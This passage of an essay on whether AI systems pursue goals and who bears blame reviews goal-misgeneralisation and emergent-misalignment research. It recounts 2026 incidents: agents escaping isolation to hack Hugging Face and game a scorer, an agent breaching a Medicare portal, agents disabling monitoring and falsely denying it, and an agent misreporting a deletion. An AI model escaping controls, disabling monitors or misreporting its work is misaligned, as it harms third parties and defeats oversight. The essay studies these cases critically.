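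A telescope, by contrast, doesn't show less detail when the observation is part of a larger project. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, though, and Everitt and colleagues point out that such a background goal could compete with the one in the prompt, so the results may not reflect a general lack of effort. All eight models are also old, so their scores are weak evidence of how persistent current AI agents are. The method is the more lasting contribution, but it only measures the pursuit of goals that people supply. A model with a perfect score would be plainly goal-directed and, in one sense, also an excellent instrument.

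### A language model in a maze

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Suppose a mouse is looking for cheese in a maze that has none. No path is better than any other, so comparing the mouse's path with the best one cannot distinguish searching from wandering. Even when there is cheese, the mouse's path won't show whether it wants this piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger.

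An experimenter can narrow down the second problem by replacing the cheese with bread. The first is harder, because the mouse's behavior makes sense only given what it believes about the maze. A mouse that heads for an empty corner may be acting sensibly on a mistaken belief.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose parameters OpenAI has published, and had it move one step at a time towards a goal square in a maze shown to it in full as text. The mazes measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from open to densely walled. For each of the 30 combinations of size and density, the model made ten attempts at each of ten mazes.

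The model made the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest mazes and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating a maze, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model was not just favouring certain directions. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every attempt, unlike William James's iron filings, which stay pressed against a card placed between them and a magnet.

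When there was no door to unlock, the model also picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the instruction to reach the goal.

The researchers trained small separate networks, called probes, to identify what was in each square of the maze using only the model's internal activity. The best probe was right about 70% of the time. It was poor at locating walls, but on average it placed both the goal and the model within two squares of their actual locations. Other probes could partly predict the model's upcoming moves. Before the model began its written reasoning, one of these predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

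Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's mistakes against the map that the probe had recovered. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the recovered map. They take this as evidence that many of the failures came from an imprecise picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That may be too generous. Two of the four directions are often equally good in an open maze, so some wrong moves would fit a blurred map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better overall than they fitted the recovered map.

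A bigger limitation is that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used its map, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model's own position was different. The replacements changed the model's moves only when made in every layer of the network at once, and not when made in a single layer. So it is uncertain whether the map they recovered guides the model's moves.

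Still, the model's activity in the experiment included an approximate record of where the goal was and a rough plan for getting there, whereas a torpedo has only a signal from its target. This is some evidence of the internal representations that some philosophers require for intentional agency, but those philosophers would also want evidence, not yet available, that the representations cause the model's behavior.

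### The coin at the end of the level

In all these experiments people supplied the goal, as Samuel would have expected. Other experiments test what happens when a trained system pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In goal misspecification, developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want, as with the booking agent that learned to collect five-star reviews. In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training, even if the reward was exactly right.

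The best-known example of misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and rewarded it only for getting the coin. When they then placed the coin elsewhere, the program still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

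A program that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a rerun in which the trained program got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that chose randomly among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained program's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the program was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. When they made the wall passable, the program ran through it and kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. In another game, the program had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. They trained it on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then gave it levels with twice as many keys as chests. The program went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although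 half the keys were useless.

These programs differ from ones that merely break down in unfamiliar surroundings. Langosco and colleagues applied Orseau's test to paths representing both kinds of failure in a simpler grid. When a path led efficiently to the goal's former location, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that it came from an agent. The probability was about 7% for a program that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point changed.

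Samuel could answer that people supplied the goal of moving right by putting every coin on the right. But the training fitted the intended goal just as well, as with the five-star reviews. The program probably learned to move right because that was easier for its kind of network.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such unplanned preferences more systematically. They trained 108 programs to find objects of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most of the programs first learned to find one object and then another. Brown and Young then put each program in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which it reached first. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that the program had never seen.

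Nothing in the training rewarded consistent choices between such pairs. Yet Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each program, and in 89.73% of the pairs they had not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the program would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Programs that preferred a feature of the first object usually still preferred it after the second round of training, even when the second object lacked that feature.

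Much of this may have a simpler explanation than a set of values. A program that has learned to approach crosses will approach whatever looks most like a cross, and degrees of resemblance can be put in a consistent order. Brown and Young could also predict the preferences quite well from the order and content of the training. That makes the preferences less mysterious, but it doesn't make them the developers' purposes, just as parents can often predict a child's tastes without sharing them.

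### Training on insecure code

Language models can also acquire dispositions that nobody specified. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. None of the examples concerned ethics or AI. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the effect largely disappeared.

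Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it is not specific to code. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (June 2026), a follow-up, lists harmful advice, unpopular aesthetic preferences and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) among the training data researchers have used to study it. As its title indicates, the paper studies how altering a model's picture of itself can change the effect.

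The result is strong evidence that people don't specify everything a model is disposed to do, since Betley and colleagues chose the insecure code but not the hostility. It is much weaker evidence that the model has a goal. The model wrote that AI should rule, but that doesn't show it would change its methods to bring this about, and most of its answers were normal. A plausible explanation is that the examples made the model more likely to write as a malicious character would. The security class result fits this, since someone who writes flawed code for a lesson isn't malicious. If this explanation is right, the model has learned a role, but it may not have the role's goals.

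### Objectives of its own

Shkolnikov (2026) takes up that question in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* and is sceptical about current models. Suppose that two coin tosses determine whether a program says it will trade on inside information and whether it says it will admit doing so. A quarter of the time, it will say that it will trade and not admit it. Anyone who reads only that announcement might see a plan to deceive, even though it was produced by chance.

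In one experiment, Shkolnikov told two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and answer only "DONE". A language model's state depends on the text so far, which was identical in every run, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When Shkolnikov later asked the models what they had chosen, their answers were spread across the ten options, which means they were reporting a choice they had not made. When the prompt instead stated a secret choice from the start, the models assigned that choice a probability of about 99.9%.

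In another experiment, Gemma and Qwen each played Alpha, a trading program that has used a tip about a merger and must report to a manager called Amy. Both models leaned more towards hiding the tip when Amy didn't already know about it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. This resembles the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, because a false report can mislead Amy only if she doesn't know about the tip, and the models' preferences changed accordingly. But the effect depended heavily on wording, and fell to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen when the questions were phrased negatively.

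A related comparison went the other way. When hiding the tip would cost Alpha its gains, telling the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns made them slightly more inclined to hide it, although it should have made them less inclined. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because checks suggested that the models had not reliably registered the financial consequences. A model that had misunderstood those consequences could have behaved this way while pursuing the objective.

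Shkolnikov also compared giving the models a motive for concealment with giving them the strategy itself. Adding the strategy raised Gemma's preference for concealment by about another 48 points and Qwen's by about another 24. So a motive was much less effective than an instruction at getting the models to adopt the strategy.

Shkolnikov uses "agency" only for behaviour driven by a system's own objective, and argues that no experiment on deception has yet demonstrated this in a language model. The objective could always have come from the prompt, the training data or the harness, which is the term *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses for the program that runs the model in a loop. An AI agent may keep working for hours only because the harness keeps calling the model. Shkolnikov suggests removing the harness or changing the prompt to see whether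 the objective persists.

This is a good test, and many AI agents would probably fail it. A booking agent has nothing to arrange until someone requests a trip, whereas an off-duty sniffer dog still wants food. But the CoinRun program had no prompt and kept running to the right after the coin had moved. Shkolnikov could reply that the program's objective came from training and so isn't its own, but this would make the standard very hard for any trained system to meet and would return to the argument from origin. Shkolnikov allows that bacteria have agency, partly because their surroundings do not fully determine their internal state. A trained network's parameters are also an internal state that its current surroundings do not determine, so Shkolnikov needs another reason to treat the two differently. Persistence is a more useful requirement than independence from training, because experimenters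 can test for it.

### Consciousness, ownership and blame

None of these experiments can show whether a system is conscious. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes Kenton and colleagues' definition as functional rather than phenomenal, meaning that it concerns what a system does, not whether it has experiences. Two programs could make the same moves in every maze and contain the same map even if only one of them felt anything. Shkolnikov's stricter standard doesn't require consciousness either.

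Experiments can provide evidence about who owns a goal, but they cannot settle the question. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun program's goal was not the one its developers intended, and varying the training can show which experiences produced a preference. Two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the program owned its goal. Someone who thinks a goal is a system's own if it guides the system's behaviour may conclude that it did, while someone who follows Jonas will say that it did not, because the program had nothing at stake.

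If an employee measured each block once, noted that she should measure again and didn't bother, her manager could fairly blame her for being careless. Gemini 1.5 Pro went through the same steps. But calling the model careless in the same sense assumes that it could owe somebody better work, and its goal-directedness score is no evidence that it could.

The experiments are more useful for deciding whether to blame developers. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the program much more likely to go after the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that a program trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could find them anywhere. Before these results, a developer whose system learned the wrong goal could say that nobody had known to look for the problem. Now, a developer who trains a delivery robot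 only in buildings where the lift is on the right has less of an excuse when the robot ignores a lift on the left.

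## What deployed AI agents have done without being asked

Outside researchers' mazes and games, AI agents have acted on other people's computers and data without being asked. An accident with an ordinary automated weapon shows that a system can do something nobody told it to do without having a goal of its own, although people often argue otherwise.

### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. Patriot batteries use radar and computers to find incoming aircraft and missiles, and fire missiles to intercept them. This battery's computer had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire in self-defence.

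A British board of inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. Their training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat, not on spotting false alarms. The board concluded that the crew had followed their rules of engagement.

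The fact that nobody wanted this outcome is not evidence that the Patriot had a purpose of its own. The missile pursued the Tornado, as a torpedo pursues a ship, but the mistake came before the launch, when the aircraft happened to meet the computer's criteria. If the Tornado had descended differently and not met them, the computer would not have looked for another reason to attack it. The accident also shows that blame can be hard to assign even when nobody suspects the machine of being an agent.

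### Malfunctions, bad orders and goals

In a malfunction, something stops working normally, as the Tornado's identification equipment probably did. When an order is badly specified, the system works normally, but its instructions cover a case their author did not have in mind, as the Patriot's criteria did. A system that pursues a goal changes what it does to bring about an outcome, whoever chose that outcome.

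Investigators can look for three signs of goal pursuit: the system keeps going after it meets an obstacle, it switches to methods that nobody specified, and it coordinates with other agents to get the same result. Each is weak evidence by itself. For example, a phone can keep redialing a busy number, and internet routers coordinate constantly. Together, the signs are much stronger evidence, especially if the new methods have little in common except the outcome they lead to.

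A system can pursue a badly worded goal with great ingenuity, so signs of ingenuity don't rule out a badly worded order. Rewording the order is a useful further check. If the unwanted behaviour then disappears, the wording was at least part of the cause.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an AI agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the instructions clearly ruled out any other route. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

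Some of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among these 198.

The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

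Most of them attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how their work would be scored, rather than to get the answers. Within hours, agents had found a general way to work out the flags. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, according to an AI analysis that Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check in detail. OpenAI ran no such check, and an agent could have passed just by submitting its flag.

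The agents spent days trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. Unlike a torpedo, they had no signal from a target to guide them, so any explanation of what they did has to mention what they had inferred about the scorer.

The agents showed all three signs of goal pursuit. When one approach stalled, they tried others. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to the rest, and agents could veto one another's plans. After one agent accidentally posted a message under another's name, 19 agents published cryptographic keys so they could sign their messages and prove who had sent them. To get results that would help the others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks.

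Neither a malfunction nor a badly specified order alone can explain this. The impossible tasks were a mistake in the test, but the instructions ruled out other routes, and the agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A third vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

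A defender of the instrument view can answer that OpenAI supplied the goal of passing the test, and that training explains much of the rest. In one example from OpenAI, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software during training gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also thinks the agents came to cooperate through improvised channels because they were trained with an official collaboration tool. If so, the case resembles CoinRun, where people chose the training but not what the system learned from it.

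OpenAI later ran ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products, and found that the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. This is close to the test Shkolnikov proposed, which changes the prompt or the harness to see whether an objective persists. The drop in break-ins shows that the models' choice of means depended heavily on the set-up, but not whether they pursued the objective of passing any less strongly.

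Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible. OpenAI then deactivated the research model. California later sued OpenAI.

People also had chances to prevent the attack. On June 27 a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by agents in an earlier ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity took down an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests on July 7, the day before the events that led to the attack began. It concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. These decisions would be open to criticism whether the agents had goals or were merely defective.

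### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicine in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had seen patient records.

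The agent showed two of the signs, carrying on after a refusal and changing its methods. There is no report that it worked with other agents. The request seems clear enough, because a human research assistant would know without being told that it ruled out breaking in.

There is little public explanation of why the agent did it. OpenAI said that its models were looking for answers to questions about Australia and "took actions we did not intend", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". He may be right, but a program that treated every refusal as a technical fault would also look for another way in. The agent's written reasoning might show whether it recognised the refusals as prohibitions. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did recognise that they were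 exceeding their task.

Albanese spoke of the agent as if it were wilful, but he complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. His main grievance was how long OpenAI took to report the breach. Its security staff had documented the breach by August 12, but the company did not tell the government until September 10, when it emailed an address for public tip-offs. A government taskforce is considering whether the breach was a crime and whether the law is adequate for AI, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is also asking why its own systems missed the intrusion.

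### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing routine programming for its staff had weakened the software that monitors for misbehaviour. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) gives a detailed account in Japanese.

In the first case, a researcher asked an agent to turn employees' feedback from Slack into test tasks, and told it not to send any messages, so that nothing would leak. The work stopped because the monitoring software could not save its findings. The researcher told the agent to save them elsewhere and start again, and the agent passed the job to a subagent. The subagent planned to keep the monitoring software's alerts on, but the main agent decided that "don't send messages" applied to the alerts too, so the subagent turned them off.

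This looks like a badly specified order. As with the hotel in Naples, the agent had to decide what a few words covered, and it decided wrongly. The alerts do not seem to have been blocking the work, so turning them off was not a way around an obstacle. The two agents coordinated only as an agent and its subagent normally do.

In the second case, an agent had to move a program to a new system, using existing code as a model. Another agent had warned it not to disable the monitoring, even temporarily. The subagent doing the work removed the monitoring anyway, to match the existing code. The main agent reported that the job was finished but did not mention the removal. When someone asked whether the monitoring was still there, the agent replied that it had not removed the running monitoring system. OpenAI calls that reply false.

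The instruction to follow existing code could explain the removal, but it doesn't explain the denial. The agent may have misunderstood which monitoring system the question was about, or it may have been hiding what had happened. As with Shkolnikov's coin-tossing program, one false statement isn't enough to tell which.

OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" for either case. It suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents may have concentrated so hard on their tasks that they neglected the safeguards, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that the company is also testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. Rewording the orders to plainly exempt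 alerts would help here, because if agents still disabled them, a misreading would no longer be a good explanation.

OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened and changed its automatic review system so that it can block attempts to turn off monitoring. The published accounts do not blame the researcher whose instruction the agent misread. Doing so would be harsh, since few people would think to exempt security alarms from a ban on messages.

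### *Agents of Chaos*

The agents in these cases were doing work for OpenAI. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied what happens when people other than an agent's owner can give it instructions. They set up six AI agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, file storage and access to a chat server, and could run commands on their own virtual machines. For two weeks, 20 researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

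Natalie, one of the researchers, told a secret to an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, Chris. She asked Ash to delete the email that contained the secret, but it had no tool for deleting emails. When she pressed it, Ash offered to reset its whole email account and did so after she confirmed. The reset cut Ash off from its email but left the message in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Ash still reported that it had deleted the secret. Chris had to set up the email again.

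Ash and other agents also obeyed strangers when a request did not look harmful. Ash handed over records of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the person asking. An agent called Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number, but then passed on the email that contained it, along with bank and medical details.

When Natalie asked Ash to delete the email, it kept trying after hitting an obstacle and found another way, but only because she kept pushing, and it never checked whether the email was gone. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely used the features that let them work unprompted, and usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. Technical faults may partly explain this. Still, these agents were far less persistent than the ones that attacked Hugging Face, so that attack doesn't show that AI agents in general pursue their goals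 relentlessly.

Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, and do not claim that the agents are moral agents. Agreeing that a machine is not responsible does not settle which people are, and the paper does not say. Natalie asked for the deletion and approved the reset, Chris gave Ash the power to carry it out, and the company behind the model trained it to be obliging. In the case of the leaked Social Security number, Shapira and colleagues ask whether responsibility lies with the person who requested the emails or with whoever created the agent without adequate safeguards, but do not answer.

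### The limits of incident reports

Public incidents are not a representative sample. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and did not try to estimate how common they are. For other incidents, what becomes public depends heavily on which companies publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws on 24 incidents from public sources, of which 21 come from Anthropic's documents about its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post, but this does not mean that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents have broken into real systems, and Anthropic and Meta have said that their own models did so during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

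Companies can also leave incidents out of their reports. Fortune (2026) reported in September that outside researchers had discovered OpenAI agents using a German wiki as a message board. The agents had tried to continue after the wiki's moderators began deleting their pages. OpenAI had not disclosed this. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode similar to others it had reported, and that there was no clear standard yet for reporting such behaviour.

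Early accounts are sometimes wrong. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the agents that attacked Hugging Face might not have considered their work cheating, but Wijk and colleagues found that many did, based on the transcripts they read. In the Medicare case, Australia's deputy prime minister said in September that the agent's dealings with other government websites appeared "entirely normal", but the timeline Information Age published in December includes the agent's failed attempt to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare.

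The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the most thorough of these accounts, but it had limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential information from the published text. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the explanation that training had rewarded cheating relies on OpenAI's word. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and stand by their findings, but they say that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting decisions.

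Wijk and colleagues also had far more text than three people could read in six days, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that ran about 5% of the agents under investigation. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and once described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

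## Moral theories of who is responsible

Who deserves blame for what an AI agent did depends on what makes anyone blameworthy. That is a question for moral theory, and even a complete record of the agent's actions would not answer it. Philosophers who have applied their theories to computers disagree about whether a machine could ever deserve blame and whether some of the harm machines do is nobody's fault.

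### Control and knowledge

The two usual conditions for moral responsibility that matter most for AI are control over the outcome and knowledge of what would probably follow. People who should have known also meet the knowledge condition. Aristotle excused people who acted under force or in ignorance. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a host who serves nut cake to a guest with a secret allergy lacks knowledge.

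These excuses don't work for people who caused their own lack of control or knowledge. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, and a host may not know about an allergy because he never reads his guests' messages. We blame the driver for drinking and the host for not reading. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether the people who make and use it are more like the driver whose brakes failed or the drunk driver.

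Suppose a hotel group licenses an AI purchasing agent from a software developer. A manager tells the agent to buy 5,000 towels for no more than £18,000. A small mill asks £20,000 and won't go below £18,800. The agent accepts that price. After the delivery, it tells the mill that £800 worth of towels arrived stained and attaches a made-up inspection report. The mill refunds the £800. Nobody told the agent to lie, and the manager sees only that it met the target.

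### Designer, artefact and user

Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), compares computers with the standard philosophical account of moral action, which has five conditions:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states, one of which is an intending to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
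4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect is on someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers can meet the last four. The purchasing agent sent a message, its internal processing caused it to do so, and the mill lost £800. But she holds that computers have no mental states. Even if their internal states counted as mental, she says, computers would lack an intending to act, because this comes from freedom. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both have a gun within reach, but only John picks one up and shoots her. In Johnson's view, the difference is that John freely formed an intending to act. Lynne Rudder Baker also thought that computers cannot form intentions, but her reason was that they lack a first-person perspective.

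Johnson admits that human freedom is "somewhat mysterious". She also accepts that some computers may be non-deterministic, but says we cannot know whether they are non-deterministic in the way people are. That uncertainty is a reason to doubt that computers can be moral agents, but it hardly supports her conclusion that they never can be. In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon objects that this idea of autonomy brings the unsettled debate about free will into the discussion of machines.

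Although Powers had earlier written with Johnson, he goes further in *On the Moral Agency of Computers* (2013). He argues that people are entirely material, so there is no ability a computer must lack in principle. If a future computer had internal states that were about the world and caused its actions, it would act for reasons of its own. In his view, it would then be a moral agent whenever it helped or harmed someone, even if it weren't conscious.

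The more useful part of Johnson's theory doesn't depend on her view of freedom. She calls computers "moral entities" because people designed them to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, which is not true of a falling rock. Suppose a child steps on a landmine many years after a battle. Nobody meant to kill that child, but designers made the mine explode when anything heavy enough pressed on it, and soldiers left it in the field. Johnson concludes that designer, artefact and user act together, and that we should evaluate all three. We can criticise the mine for being indiscriminate without thinking it deserves punishment.

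Johnson applies the same reasoning to a program that looks for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns which methods work best. The designer and the user may not know exactly what the program is doing, but she says this makes no difference, because it only means they are taking a risk. That seems right for this program, whose user wants it to break into computers. It is less clear for the hotel manager, who wanted cheap towels and took a culpable risk only if there was some reason to expect cheating. We can use Johnson's theory to decide whose conduct to examine, but not how much each person should have known.

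### Surrogate agents

Johnson and Powers, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, compare computer agents with lawyers, stockbrokers and performers' managers, who are surrogate agents in that they act for a client within a role. Tollon mentions a modern equivalent, trading bots that buy and sell cryptocurrency for someone who has set only a few parameters. A surrogate's role comes with standards of diligence and limits on authority, and a client can sue a surrogate who violates them. Johnson and Powers suggest developing such standards for computer agents too, perhaps before anyone uses the agents.

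The comparison fits the purchasing agent well and shows why pursuing someone else's goal is not an excuse. A lawyer who forges evidence has committed forgery even if it serves the client's aims.

However, many of a role's duties protect the client, and here the client gained £800 at the mill's expense. The standards would also have to cover the agent's duties to outsiders, such as never reporting an inspection that did not happen. The agent does not mind penalties as a broker would, which was Schmitz and Bryson's point, so the rules will have little force unless some person has to answer when the agent breaks them. Johnson and Powers ask whether computer agents, their designers or both should be accountable, and in what form.

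### Accountable without being responsible

Floridi and Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), separate accountability from responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they count a computer system as a moral agent if we can usefully describe it as interactive, autonomous and adaptive. It must act as if it had intentions and could make choices, but it doesn't need free will. When such a system does harm, people can hold it accountable by modifying or deleting it, but it is not responsible. Floridi and Sanders take much the same view of dogs.

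Whether a system qualifies depends on the "level of abstraction", roughly how much of its inner workings we describe. To the mill, the purchasing agent is a negotiator that makes offers and changes tactics, while to an engineer it is a fixed set of numbers that turns text into more text.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses the difference between these views against Floridi and Sanders. It argues that if a fixed table controls an agent, the designer's view shows that it is not a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. It would take a further argument to show that the developer of a language model whose parameters no longer change also bears full responsibility, because nobody can look up what a trained model will do the way they could with a simple table.

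Floridi and Sanders's proposal lets people act quickly. The hotel group could switch off the purchasing agent on the day the mill complained, without first working out who was at fault. Floridi and Sanders also hope that people will be "less likely to assign responsibility at any cost" to a human being.

Johnson objects that calling computers moral agents disconnects what they do from the people who make and deploy them. This danger is real, because deleting the agent does not compensate the mill, and an agent with the same training may well do the same thing next month. But the proposal still allows the people to be investigated as well, just as a town can put down a dangerous dog and also fine its owner. *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) assesses whether the theory justifies attributing moral agency to AI.

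### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms are neither autonomous nor even accountable, mainly because they are not sentient. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experiences, and Véliz considers algorithms a functional kind of moral zombie. On her view, understanding what it means to hurt someone requires having felt pain, and a thing that feels nothing cannot value anything. The purchasing agent's list of priorities could include "honesty", with a number for its importance, but the agent could not care about honesty or act for moral reasons.

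This helps explain why it seems pointless to reproach the purchasing agent. We reproach people partly to make them see what they have done to someone, and an apology from a system that feels nothing would be only text. The argument applies much less to the developer, the hotel group and the manager, whose responsibility would still depend on what each did and knew.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, objects to Véliz's claim that responsibility requires sentience. Courtenage argues that children are conscious but not responsible, and that companies are responsible but not conscious. The example of children doesn't contradict Véliz's claim, which is not that sentience is enough for responsibility. The example of companies is better, but a company has employees who can understand harm and feel remorse, and Courtenage's own theory relies on a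 company's members to explain why it is responsible.

### Machines as manipulated people

Courtenage begins by asking why machines could not be responsible if companies can. People create both for a purpose, and both can have procedures for comparing options. A company can write a definition of harm into its policies, and a programmer can write one into a machine.

Courtenage argues that a machine always has an excuse, because its designers determine its beliefs and desires in the same way that a secret manipulator determines a person's. Suppose X secretly makes sure Y can only do things that harm Z, but leaves Y to choose among them. Y may still be responsible, because Y may really want to do what Y chooses. But if X secretly plants the desire to harm Z in Y's mind, Y is not responsible, even though Y acts on that desire.

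He considers two ways in which a machine might escape its design. It might rewrite its own code, but it would use its original design to decide what to rewrite. It might choose at random, but its designers would have decided to include the randomness. A company does escape its design, because its members have free will that the design does not control, and they can give the company new goals.

When someone manipulates a person into doing harm, we normally blame the manipulator. Courtenage leaves open who is responsible instead of the machine, and doesn't conclude from such cases that designers are responsible for whatever their machines do. He is right to be careful. The purchasing agent's developers may have trained it to meet targets, but none of them deliberately gave it a desire to invent stains. The comparison with manipulation is least convincing for behaviour that nobody planned, and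 it is also hardest to find a responsible person for such behaviour.

Courtenage allows one possible exception for machines with a "weak" design. He imagines a robot whose general goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn how from the people around it. Such a robot might be free enough to be responsible, although he does not say how weak the design would have to be. An AI agent that is given a one-sentence goal and works out how to achieve it arguably resembles this robot in part. But it would be odd if a developer could make a product responsible for fraud just by specifying it less precisely. At least, a vague design should not reduce the developer's share of the blame.

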